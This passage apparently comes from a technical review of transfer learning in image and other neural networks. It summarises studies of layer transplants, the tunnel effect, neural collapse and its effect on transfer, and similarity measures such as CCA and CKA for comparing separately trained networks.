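This was surprising because people had mainly used transfer to avoid overfitting on small datasets, and the new task had about 645,000 pictures. Longer training does not explain the gain, since the transplanted networks beat the copied-back ones by 1.4 points after the same total number of training steps. Having learned from different pictures seems to have helped even after long retraining.

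Late layers were therefore a good starting point for the new task, although they did worse when frozen. But a good starting point need not contain reusable features. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, trained a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, then gave it a new set of random labels to memorise. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch on the old labels saved about one epoch on the new ones. Pre-training on pictures made of random pixels also helped, and for a while it saved more epochs than it took.

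Yu and Guth traced part of the effect to the size of the weights. The final classifier's weights had grown more than twentyfold, and scaling them back to their original size removed the classifier's contribution. The convolutional layers still helped after the same correction, so their contribution must have come from the structure of the weights.

These experiments measured training speed, not accuracy on new pictures, so they don't overturn the 1.6-point gain. Larger weights are also unlikely to explain that gain, since the copied-back networks started from trained weights too and did not improve in the same way. But faster learning after a transplant is weak evidence that the copied features are general. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) controls for the scale of the weights by copying the first blocks of a network and filling the others with random weights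 that match the statistics of the trained ones.

### Limits of the original experiment

All these results come from one architecture and may not hold for others. Training a single network took about nine and a half days on a graphics processor, so Yosinski and colleagues had only a few networks for each layer. They point out that the fine-tuned transplants gave almost identical results at layers 5, 6 and 7, even though the upper layers started from different random weights, which suggests that repeated runs would agree.

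In an AlexNet, the first five layers are convolutional and the last three are fully connected. Specificity became the main cause of the drop in performance at layers 6 and 7, the first two fully connected layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of layer type.

The tasks were also similar, because even the man-made and natural sets required a network to name the main object in a photograph. Later studies tested tasks that differed in the kind of picture and tasks that differed in what the network had to do with it.

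### Equations and radar images

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, repeated the transplants on a problem that did not involve images. Their networks had four hidden layers and computed the electric potential at a given position in a square containing a small charge. Moving the charge changed the task. They trained networks with the charge at the centre, then transplanted layers from these into networks for a charge nearer to one side.

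They divided the final loss of the transplanted network by that of the copied-back one, so a ratio of 1 means a perfectly general layer. The ratio was about 5 for layers 1 and 2, within the margin of error for a general layer, and about 100,000 for layer 4. For layer 3, the ratio depended on the width of the network, falling from about 64 with 8 units per layer to about 18 with 16.

The rest of the 2014 pattern did not recur. Co-adaptation was a possible problem only in the narrowest networks, and fine-tuned transplants had no advantage. General early layers and specific late ones therefore appear in a very different kind of network too, but the harm from breaking co-adaptation seems to depend on the network and the problem.

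Magill and colleagues also explained what made the first layer general. In their widest networks, it encoded a point's position in the square, including how close it was to the walls, corners and centre. A network needs this information wherever the charge is. Networks trained separately for different charge positions also learned similar first layers, so in this case the layers that transferred well also recurred across networks.

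Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, trained AlexNet networks on ImageNet, on radar images of land cover, or on radar images of military vehicles. They then transferred the convolutional layers to a new task, distinguishing three types of cargo ship in satellite radar images, with only 300 training pictures. The table shows accuracy on ships, in per cent. A network trained only on the ships reached 84.4%.

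| Last frozen layer | ImageNet | Land cover | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |

Transplanting the first ImageNet layer clearly helped with radar images, but transplanting the fifth was worse than transplanting none. Layers learned on radar images stayed useful further up the network. When Huang and colleagues copied layers back to the ship task, accuracy hardly changed, so co-adaptation does not explain the drop.

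However, they use a different definition, counting a layer as generic if the transplanted network beats one trained from scratch. This standard is easy to meet with 300 training pictures, because the network trained from scratch has so little to learn from. A layer can pass even if it has lost a lot of useful detail, and the same layer might fail if there were more ship pictures to train on. The margins can also be tiny. On the test set of 346 pictures, the advantage of ImageNet's third layer over training from scratch was a single picture.

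Layers can also transfer poorly between tasks that use similar images. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller network to reconstruct unlabelled radar images. Transplanting its layers gave worse results than training from scratch at layer 2, and at layer 5 accuracy on ships was only 68%. *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding* (2022) reports a milder version of this problem with brain images. After a network was trained to reconstruct the images, freezing between two and four of its five convolutional layers did not reduce classification accuracy, but freezing the fifth as well reduced it from 86% to 80%.

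Networks can stand in for the small-scale turbulence that a fluid simulation is too coarse to calculate. *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (2022) found that when such a network is applied to a different flow, the layers nearest the input are the best ones to retrain. This is the reverse of the usual advice from image classification, which is to retrain the layers nearest the output. Early layers transfer well when the old and new tasks need the same basic features, but different flows may need different ones.

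### Newer networks

Two studies from 2026 apply similar designs to newer kinds of network, although neither uses the copied-back control.

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) studies networks that each store a picture by returning the colour at any given position. The study trained five shared layers on ten pictures at once, then froze the first few layers, gave the rest new random weights and fitted the network to a new picture. The pictures were faces, brain scans or ordinary photographs, and the new picture could be of a different kind from the original ten.

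One architecture did best with only the first layer frozen, and the other with the first two. In the first architecture, deeper layers had memorised outlines from the original pictures, and each additional frozen layer made the copy of the new picture markedly worse. Freezing helped partly because training was short, which left less time to adjust many layers. Still, these networks have no classes, so late layers can become specific without clustering by class.

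*IRIS* tests large vision transformers on tasks such as estimating depth and finding edges. It leaves the early blocks of six pretrained networks unchanged and adds small trainable corrections to the weights of the later blocks. Starting the corrections about a quarter of the way through the network worked best for the DINOv3 family, while for another network, AIMv2, the best starting point was about a tenth of the way through. Correcting only the last few blocks worked much worse.

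That fits the idea that early layers are reusable, but the experiment differs from the 2014 one because the later blocks kept their pretrained weights instead of starting from random ones. Correcting fewer blocks also leaves fewer weights to train, which may explain the poor results near the output. The scores are rescaled within each network, so they show which starting point is best but not how much accuracy depends on it.

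The new task matters in vision transformers too. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) found that pretrained early layers changed much less during fine-tuning than early layers trained from scratch. But when the new task was to reconstruct the picture instead of classifying it, the changes began in earlier layers. The paper suggests that reconstruction needs low-level detail that the pretrained layers had learned to discard.

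### Transfer without a measure of clustering

Yosinski and colleagues measured only accuracy, not within-class variation, distances between class means or any other indicator of clustering. They trained for a fixed number of steps rather than until the training error reached zero. The term "neural collapse" was introduced six years later.

The 8-point loss at layer 7 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The layer may have compressed differences within the old classes that the new classes needed, or it may have kept much of the variation, but in features of little use for the new classes. An experimenter would have to measure clustering and transfer in the same layers of the same networks to tell these explanations apart.

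People sometimes use probe accuracy to decide which layers to retrain. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer that searches telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The paper reports freezing blocks 1 to 8 and retraining blocks 9 to 12, partly because probe accuracy stayed below 80% up to block 8 and rose to 92% at block 9. It also compares activations before and after the network was adapted to the telescope's images, and reports large changes in the last three blocks and substantial changes in the first two. The probes show where a linear classifier can start to recognise lenses, but they don't show which blocks contain general features.

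## How late layers fare on new tasks

Since Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, researchers have measured clustering and transfer in the same networks, and some have made the clusters tighter or looser. In most of these experiments, tighter clusters made frozen features less useful for unfamiliar classes. The size of this effect varied widely, and networks trained on many varied pictures sometimes showed no decline in their late layers.

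### The tunnel

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, divided image classifiers into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the activations and add little accuracy. To find the boundary, the researchers fitted a linear probe to every layer and looked for the first whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They also tried a threshold of 98%.

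| Network | Dataset | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of VGG-19's layers came after this point. The boundary is less clear in the ResNet-34, where the stricter threshold moves it by nine layers.

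Masarczyk and colleagues also estimated the rank of each layer's activations, ignoring any direction with less than a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. It stayed higher in the ResNet-34. In VGG-19, the activations for each picture also moved closer to their class mean, and the class means moved apart. This resembles neural collapse, in which ten class means differ along only nine directions.

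The researchers tested the layers on new classes by training networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitting probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy on the new classes was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it, as did the rank. They saw the same pattern when they trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10. With more training classes, the tunnel was shorter and accuracy on the new classes began to fall at a later layer. In a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset, the tunnel started at layer 9 when training used three of the classes and at layer 17 when it used all ten.

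When Masarczyk and colleagues added layers to the fully connected network, the tunnel still began at layer 4 but became longer. The middle layer can therefore fall in the extractor of one network but in the tunnel of a deeper one.

The compression starts long before the terminal phase of training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. The tunnel is therefore not just a result of training past zero error, even though its layers end up closely resembling collapsed ones.

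### Where the tunnel starts and how often it appears

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested the tunnel effect under more varied conditions and changed the definition of where a tunnel begins. Masarczyk and colleagues had used accuracy on the original task, which identifies the layers that this task hardly needs. Harun and colleagues argue that the definition should instead depend on performance on out-of-distribution data (classes or datasets the network wasn't trained on), because poor performance there is central to the idea of a tunnel. They start the tunnel at the layer where a probe for the new dataset does best, provided that this layer comes before the last hidden layer.

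The two definitions can put the end of the extractor at very different layers. Harun and colleagues trained a 17-layer VGG network on ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Probes trained on the network's layers reached 95% of the final accuracy on the original classes at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets was already falling from layer 9. The layers in between improved accuracy on the original classes while reducing it on the new datasets. The original definition would count these layers as part of the extractor, which would hide the conflict between the two tasks.

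The new definition also gives a measure of the tunnel's strength:

performance retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last hidden layer / probe accuracy at the best layer).

If the best layer reaches 50% accuracy on a new dataset and the last hidden layer reaches 40%, the network retains 80% of its best accuracy. Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks, 52 on ImageNet-100 and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and tested each on eight other datasets, using 8,604 linear probes in total.

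| Tunnel | Average performance retained | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | below 80% | 39 |
| Medium | 80% to 90% | 13 |
| Weak | 90% to 95% | 8 |
| Negligible | 95% or more | 4 |

The researchers deliberately included conditions that they expected to produce tunnels, such as tiny pictures and training without data augmentation, so these counts don't show how common tunnels are among networks in general use. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Adding random crops and flips raised average retained performance from 64% to 78%. An 11-layer VGG network retained 89%, compared with 69% for a 17-layer one. In VGG networks trained on small pictures, removing the steps that shrink the picture in the first two stages raised the figure from 65% to 84%.

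Masarczyk and colleagues linked shorter tunnels to more classes, but datasets with more classes often have more pictures too. Harun and colleagues varied the two separately. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel, even though the total stayed at 10,000 pictures. Increasing the number of pictures per class from 100 to 700, with 100 classes, had relatively little effect.

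Harun and colleagues also tested eight publicly available networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of them without labels. Six were vision transformers or ConvNeXt networks, a newer convolutional design, and none of these had a tunnel. The other two were ResNet-50 networks, and both had a weak tunnel. They therefore revised the hypothesis. In the new version, the extractor gets longer as the training data becomes more diverse, until the tunnel disappears.

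A network without a tunnel can still have a last hidden layer that is specific in Yosinski and colleagues' sense. They compared transplanted layers with a network trained on the new task, whereas this measure compares layers of the same network. If the last hidden layer retains 100%, that means only that no earlier layer works better with a linear classifier. The last hidden layer could still be much worse than one trained on the new classes.

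### Exchanging the late layers of two tasks

Late layers could hurt performance on a new task because their features suit only the old classes, or because they compress any input into a few directions. Masarczyk and colleagues tried to find out which by training a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They saved the extractor (the early layers) and the tunnel (the late layers) after each stage, then combined the first extractor with the second tunnel. Accuracy on the first five classes was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% for the first extractor with its own tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel compresses in much the same way whatever the task.

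That would mean the late layers hurt performance on new tasks even though they are not specialised in particular classes. But the second tunnel began as a copy of the first, and tunnel layers change little during training, so the two may have stayed similar.

Harun and colleagues could not reproduce the result with a ResNet-18 trained on two sets of 50 ImageNet-100 classes. Swapping the tunnel lowered accuracy on the first set from 64% to 38% with small pictures, and from 74% to 54% with 224 by 224 pixel ones. This network's late layers had learned something specific to their classes. The two experiments differ in architecture, number of classes and type of picture, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

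### Changing how tightly the classes cluster

Deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides clustering, so comparing layers of one network can't show that clustering causes poor transfer. Kornblith and colleagues instead compared the same layer, the last hidden one, across the networks they had trained with nine different objectives. They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class / average distance between all pictures),

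where the distance between two activation vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. R² is 0 when pictures of a class are no closer together than other pictures, and 1 when all activation vectors of a class point in the same direction.

Ordinary cross-entropy separated the classes least, with an R² of 0.35, and squared error separated them most, with 0.85. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 77.0% and 77.2%. But when the researchers froze the networks and trained linear classifiers for eight other datasets, the average accuracy was about 76% for cross-entropy and 48% for squared error. Across the training objectives, class separation and transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

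The objectives also changed other properties of the layer. About 93% of its activations were nonzero with cross-entropy, but fewer than 25% were with squared error and two of the other objectives. A better-controlled comparison uses one objective, cosine softmax, and changes only its temperature. This objective scores each class by the cosine between the activation vector and the class's weight vector, divided by the temperature. At a higher temperature the scores cover a narrower range, so the network has to align the vectors more closely to reach the same confidence.

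| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Average accuracy on eight new datasets | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 76.0% | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.36 | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 69.7% | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.69 | 64.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 58.9% | 25.7% |

Raising the temperature above 0.04 separates the classes further. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changes, but the frozen features' accuracy on the new datasets falls by almost 11 points. This is the clearest evidence that tighter clustering reduces transfer, although changing the temperature may also affect the layer in other ways.

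Transfer declined well before full collapse, in networks where most of the variance was still within classes. If all activation vectors have length 1 and the classes are equally large, 1 − R² is the within-class share of the variance. Under the 20% limit that Rangamani and colleagues used for a collapsed layer, only the networks trained with squared error would count as collapsed.

Clustering does not explain every difference in transfer. Data augmentation weakened the tunnel in Harun and colleagues' experiments, but Kornblith and colleagues found that it raised ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much. So augmentation may improve late layers in some way other than by reducing clustering.

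Fine-tuning the whole network almost removed the effect of the training objective, as it had with the car pictures described earlier. Averaged across all eight datasets, the best objective beat cross-entropy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The objectives had mainly affected the last few blocks, which also change substantially during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning does not always remove the difference. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to sort eight CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, animals and objects. They saved the network at several points in training, then fine-tuned each saved version to recognise all eight classes separately. The versions that had collapsed more on their training images ended up less accurate, and a similar experiment on MNIST gave the same result. The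 versions also differed in how long they had been trained, and longer training may have made the weights harder to adapt for reasons other than collapse.

Complete collapse, on new pictures as well as training pictures, would be far more damaging. Hui and colleagues calculate that if a network sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and collapsed completely, a classifier using its frozen features could identify at most 20% of the pictures correctly. Real networks do not collapse completely, as Yang and colleagues' experiment with merged classes showed.

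### Separate layers for old and new classes

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to weaken collapse in one part of a network and strengthen it in another. They placed two extra layers, called a projector, between the main network, or encoder, and the final classifier. They then changed both parts:

- **Encoder.** They added a term to the loss that pushes each picture's activation vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. They also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which calculates its averages separately for each picture, and standardised the weights.
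- **Projector.** They fixed its weights as simplex ETFs, the arrangement found in neural collapse, and scaled its output vectors to length 1.

The networks were trained on ImageNet-100, and probes for eight other datasets were fitted to the encoder and the projector. The table also includes unmodified networks. A higher NC1 value means looser clusters. The transfer error is the average share of images in the eight datasets that a probe mislabels.

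| Network | Measure | Unmodified network | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | NC1 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| | Transfer error | 49.5% | 41.9% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | NC1 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 0.34 |
| | Transfer error | 49.4% | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| Small vision transformer | NC1 | 2.47 | 5.77 | 2.75 |
| | Transfer error | 52.7% | 52.6% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the encoder had looser clusters and a lower transfer error than the projector. The projector was better at the original task and at recognising pictures that belonged to none of the training classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the VGG17's projector accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 88% for its encoder. Collapse can therefore be useful in a layer that only has to handle the original classes.

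The comparison with unmodified networks is weaker evidence that collapse causes poor transfer, because NC1 alone can't explain the vision transformer's results. The changes more than doubled the encoder's NC1 value but left its transfer error almost the same. The projector's clusters were slightly looser than the unmodified network's, yet the projector's transfer error was almost 11 points higher.

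Normalisation also accounts for much of the improvement in the VGG17. When the researchers kept the other changes but used batch normalisation, the encoder's clusters were still looser than the unmodified network's (its NC1 value was 1.40), but its transfer error was slightly worse, at 52.0% compared with 49.5%. Switching to group normalisation lowered the error to 41.9%. Looser clusters may have contributed to this gain, but Harun and colleagues also point out that batch normalisation suits new data poorly because the statistics of new data differ from those of the training data.

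### The case for collapse

Galanti and colleagues study the problem of learning new classes from only one or five pictures each, where tight clusters have a clear advantage. Suppose a classifier estimates each class's mean from n examples and assigns a picture to the class with the nearest mean. On average, the squared error of each estimate is the within-class variance divided by n. If a new class forms a tight cluster, even a single example lies close to the true mean.

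Let V be their measure of clustering, the average variance of two classes divided by the squared distance between their means. For k equally large classes, they prove that the expected error of the nearest-mean classifier is at most

16(k − 1) V (1 + 1/n),

with V averaged over pairs of classes. For five classes with five examples each, this comes to about 77V. Guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, so the bound is useful only when V is below about 0.01. If each class spreads out equally in all directions, the last factor becomes 1/p + 1/n, where p is the number of activations. With hundreds of activations, the bound is then about 13V.

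The bound applies to new classes only if they cluster tightly too. To show when this happens, Galanti and colleagues treat whole classes as learning theory usually treats individual examples, assuming that the training and new classes are drawn at random from the same collection. If the network clusters its training classes well, it should also cluster new ones well on average. The gap in clustering between training and new classes shrinks roughly as 1/√l for l training classes, so four times as many training classes would halve it. The proof also requires the means of any two classes to stay a minimum distance apart, which the researchers acknowledge they can't guarantee.

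They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes from several datasets, froze them and fitted a linear classifier to five new classes at a time. With more training classes, the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy improved. On Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark for learning from few examples, the basic version of their method reached 58% accuracy with one example per class, where guessing would give 20%. The other methods in their comparison, many designed specially for such tasks, ranged from 43% to 66%.

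New classes formed much looser clusters than the training classes did on every dataset except one of handwritten characters. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) similarly reports that collapse carries over to new classes "to a certain degree" and strengthens with more training classes.

### Why the two sides disagree

Galanti and colleagues vary the number of classes, whereas Kornblith and colleagues keep the same 1,000 classes and vary how tightly the network clusters them. Both findings can be true. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments, training on more classes made the task harder, which loosened the clusters of the training classes, but the clusters of new classes became tighter. The networks that transferred best therefore had looser clusters for the training classes, as in Kornblith and colleagues' results.

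Galanti and colleagues also got slightly better results when they chose the network from the first 60 epochs that was most accurate on new pictures of the training classes. They did this to avoid overfitting to the training data and classes later in training. This suggests that the final stage of training, when the training classes usually form tighter clusters, does not necessarily help with new classes.

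Compression can help or hurt on new classes, depending on which differences it removes. Suppose two new classes each have a variance of 1 and their means are 6 apart, as in the earlier two-class example, so V is 0.028. If a later layer halves the distance between the means and lowers the variance to 0.5, V doubles to 0.056 and the classes become harder to tell apart. If it halves the distance but lowers the variance to 0.1, V falls to 0.011 and they become easier to tell apart. Tight clusters for the old classes don't show whether the new ones have become easier or harder to separate. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) refines this condition for networks trained without labels, requiring variation to be small only along the directions that distinguish the new classes.

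The number of examples in the new task may also matter. Reducing irrelevant variation is especially useful when there is one example per class, whereas a classifier trained on many examples can learn to ignore that variation and make better use of fine detail. But direct tests with few examples conflict. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which stronger class separation improved learning from few examples, and another in which a change to the training objective weakened separation and raised accuracy.

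Tight clusters are most useful when the new task includes classes the network was trained on. Kornblith and colleagues retrained the final classifier for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 pictures not used to train the networks. This time, networks with greater class separation did better. Slightly stronger separation consistently helped on only one transfer dataset, a collection of cat and dog breeds. The same explanation fits there, because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

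New classes that merely resemble the old ones can become easier or harder to distinguish. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analysed this mathematically for a network with one hidden layer after a single training step. With two equally large training classes, the important direction is

β = (average picture of class 1 − average picture of class 2) / 2.

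The part of the features that comes from training depends on a new picture x mainly through the product β · x. For a new class with average picture μ, the sign of β · μ shows which training class it resembles, and the size of the product shows how strongly. This leads to three cases for a pair of new classes:

- If they resemble different training classes, greater similarity makes each cluster tighter and moves the two clusters apart.
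- If they resemble the same training class, each cluster still becomes tighter, but the two become harder to separate.
- If β · μ is close to zero for both, training hardly helps to distinguish them, and the network relies on its random starting weights.

A network trained to tell cats from trucks should therefore separate leopards from buses more easily than leopards from lynxes. The single training step is a severe simplification, but the researchers found similar trends with more steps and more layers.

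They also trained ResNets on pictures of cars, birds, shop products or clothing and tested them on unseen classes of all four kinds. In 29 of 32 experiments, the unseen classes clustered better when the network had trained on the same kind of object. Adding all the ImageNet classes to the training data gave no clear advantage over adding only the related ones. So more training classes help mainly when they resemble the new classes. This fits Galanti and colleagues' assumption that old and new classes come from the same collection.

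Yoo and colleagues then tested the prediction about unseen classes that resemble the same training class. They removed unseen classes that overlapped in this way and measured how often a picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. On average, this accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than after removing the same number of unseen classes at random. The effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of almost 13.

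*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that in large pretrained transformers, the best layer for a probe is closer to the input when the new data differ more from the original training data. This is consistent with the tunnel effect, although most evidence on tunnels and collapse comes from networks trained for a single task.

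## Comparing separately trained networks layer by layer

Researchers can also study a layer by training several networks separately and checking whether that layer is similar in each. In the simplest version, the networks differ only in their random starting weights. Their early layers are very similar, and their deeper layers are usually less so. This seems to conflict with neural collapse, which should give the last hidden layers of all the networks the same arrangement.

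Activation number 7 in one network has no particular connection to activation number 7 in a separately trained one, and any comparison of their layers has to account for this. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) studied the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. For each activation they calculated a reliability, the share of its variation between pictures that would reappear in a network with different starting weights. When they compared activations by number, the reliability was 0.003. They then used half of the test pictures to find the rotation that best lined up the networks. On the other half, the reliability rose to 0.813, so the networks had learned much the same thing but spread it differently across their activations.

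### Matching individual neurons

Early studies looked for pairs of neurons that behave alike. *Convergent Learning* compared networks based on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. It matched each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. The table shows how many neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match |
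|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A neuron with no single match in the other network may still correspond to a combination of neurons there. In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few neurons (4.7 on average in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2) predicted a neuron in the other network about as well as a weighted sum of all of them. In layers 3 to 5, even a weighted sum of all the neurons predicted poorly. The researchers could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

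*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* found little similarity between groups of neurons in most convolutional layers. Two groups matched if each neuron in either group was, within a set tolerance, a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. Some networks matched well near the output, which the paper attributes to accurate networks having to produce similar outputs. A less accurate VGG16, trained on ImageNet, showed no such similarity.

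Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found more agreement between single neurons. They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks on ImageNet, each from different starting weights, and paired the neurons one to one. Depending on the architecture, the average correlation between paired neurons was 0.72 to 0.80 in the best-matched layer and 0.20 to 0.29 in the worst, which leaves most of a neuron's behaviour there unmatched. Randomly rotating one network's activations almost always lowered the score, so networks tend to assign similar features to single neurons.

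Kapoor and colleagues also found that aligning the layers with a rotation worked much better than pairing neurons, and almost as well as using an unrestricted linear map. Most of the mismatch between neurons therefore arises because the networks arrange pictures similarly but in different orientations.

### Centered kernel alignment

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers without matching their neurons. It finds a weighted sum of one layer's activations and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result stays the same under any reversible linear transformation of either layer.

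Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 that a score with this property ignores too much. They proved that it cannot distinguish two layers if the pictures' activation vectors are linearly independent in each, which requires each layer to have at least as many activations as there are pictures. CCA also gives directions along which the pictures barely differ the same weight as directions along which they differ greatly.

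Their alternative was CKA. Let X be a table with one row per picture and one column per activation, with the mean of each column subtracted. Let Y be the same kind of table for another layer, using the same pictures. The most common version, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

CKA compares how the two layers arrange the pictures. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of the first layer's activations for every pair of pictures, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second layer. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the two layers' activations are uncorrelated.

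CKA can compare layers with different numbers of activations, because both matrices have one row and one column per picture. Rotating a layer's activations, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching the activations along a single direction changes CKA, even though a linear classifier could still separate the same pictures.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which pictures vary most. Suppose two layers share one pattern of variation across the pictures, with variance 9. Each also has a weaker pattern, with variance 1, that is unrelated to anything in the other layer. CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, while the average squared correlation from CCA is 0.5. CKA can therefore be high even when two layers represent small differences between pictures in completely unrelated ways.

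### Which layers correspond

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten networks that had the same ten-layer architecture but different starting weights. Leaving out the output layer, they found the most similar layer in another network for each layer of one network and checked whether it was the corresponding one. A random guess would be right roughly one time in ten.

| Score | Correct layer found |
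|---|---|
| CCA, two versions | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| CCA after removing weak directions, two versions | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| CCA weighted by importance | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA was far better than the scores based on CCA at finding corresponding layers in these networks, but not in transformers trained to translate English into German. In those, the CCA scores found the correct layer 76% to 96% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer the researchers took the activations.

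The test also only ranks similarity, so a layer passes if its counterpart is more similar to it than any other layer is, even if the two differ considerably. A success rate of 99.3% shows that networks go through similar stages in the same order, but not that each stage is nearly identical across networks.

Wider networks had more similar layers, and early layers needed less width than later ones to reach a high similarity score. Kornblith and colleagues' finding that only early layers are similar across datasets came from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training produced this similarity, since trained and untrained networks were much less alike. Both datasets consist of small colour photographs, so the change between them is fairly mild. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on ImageNet and on Places-365, a collection of scenes, have similar layers, but they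 warn that apparent agreement between networks depends heavily on the similarity score used.

Kornblith and colleagues also looked at which directions the layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared. The last hidden layer had 64 activations, but the two networks shared only about ten directions there, as many as there were classes. This fits neural collapse, first described a year later, because ten class means differ along nine directions.

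CKA can also compare layers within a network. Kornblith and colleagues made a ten-layer network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling them raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but repeating them eight times lowered it to 91.3%. In that deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of linear probes stopped rising less than halfway through the network. These late layers resemble the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues later described. ResNets did not show the same problem.

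Late layers can resemble one another within a network without resembling those of another network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) examined blocks of similar layers that appear in very wide or very deep networks. Layers inside these blocks were highly dissimilar between networks trained from different starting weights, while layers outside them still showed some similarity.

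### Ten networks and a thousand pictures

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, asked how much a network's layers depend on chance. Their concern was neuroscience, where researchers often compare the brain with a single trained network. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. All ten saw the same pictures in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. The copies were about equally accurate, at 84.4% to 85.9%. The researchers then compared each layer across the networks:

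1. They recorded the activations for 1,000 test pictures, 100 from each class.
2. For each network, they calculated the distance between every pair of pictures, which gave a table of 499,500 distances.
3. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, they correlated the two tables and squared the result.

They called the squared correlation representational consistency. It is 1 if the distances in one network perfectly predict those in the other, and 0 if the two sets of distances are uncorrelated. They measured the distance between two pictures with correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the pictures' activation vectors.

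The first layers were highly consistent, but consistency fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in the seven-layer All-CNN-7. These figures are squared correlations, so they correspond to ordinary correlations of 0.66 and 0.84. Even so, the networks differed substantially. Changing the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as training on entirely different pictures of the same classes.

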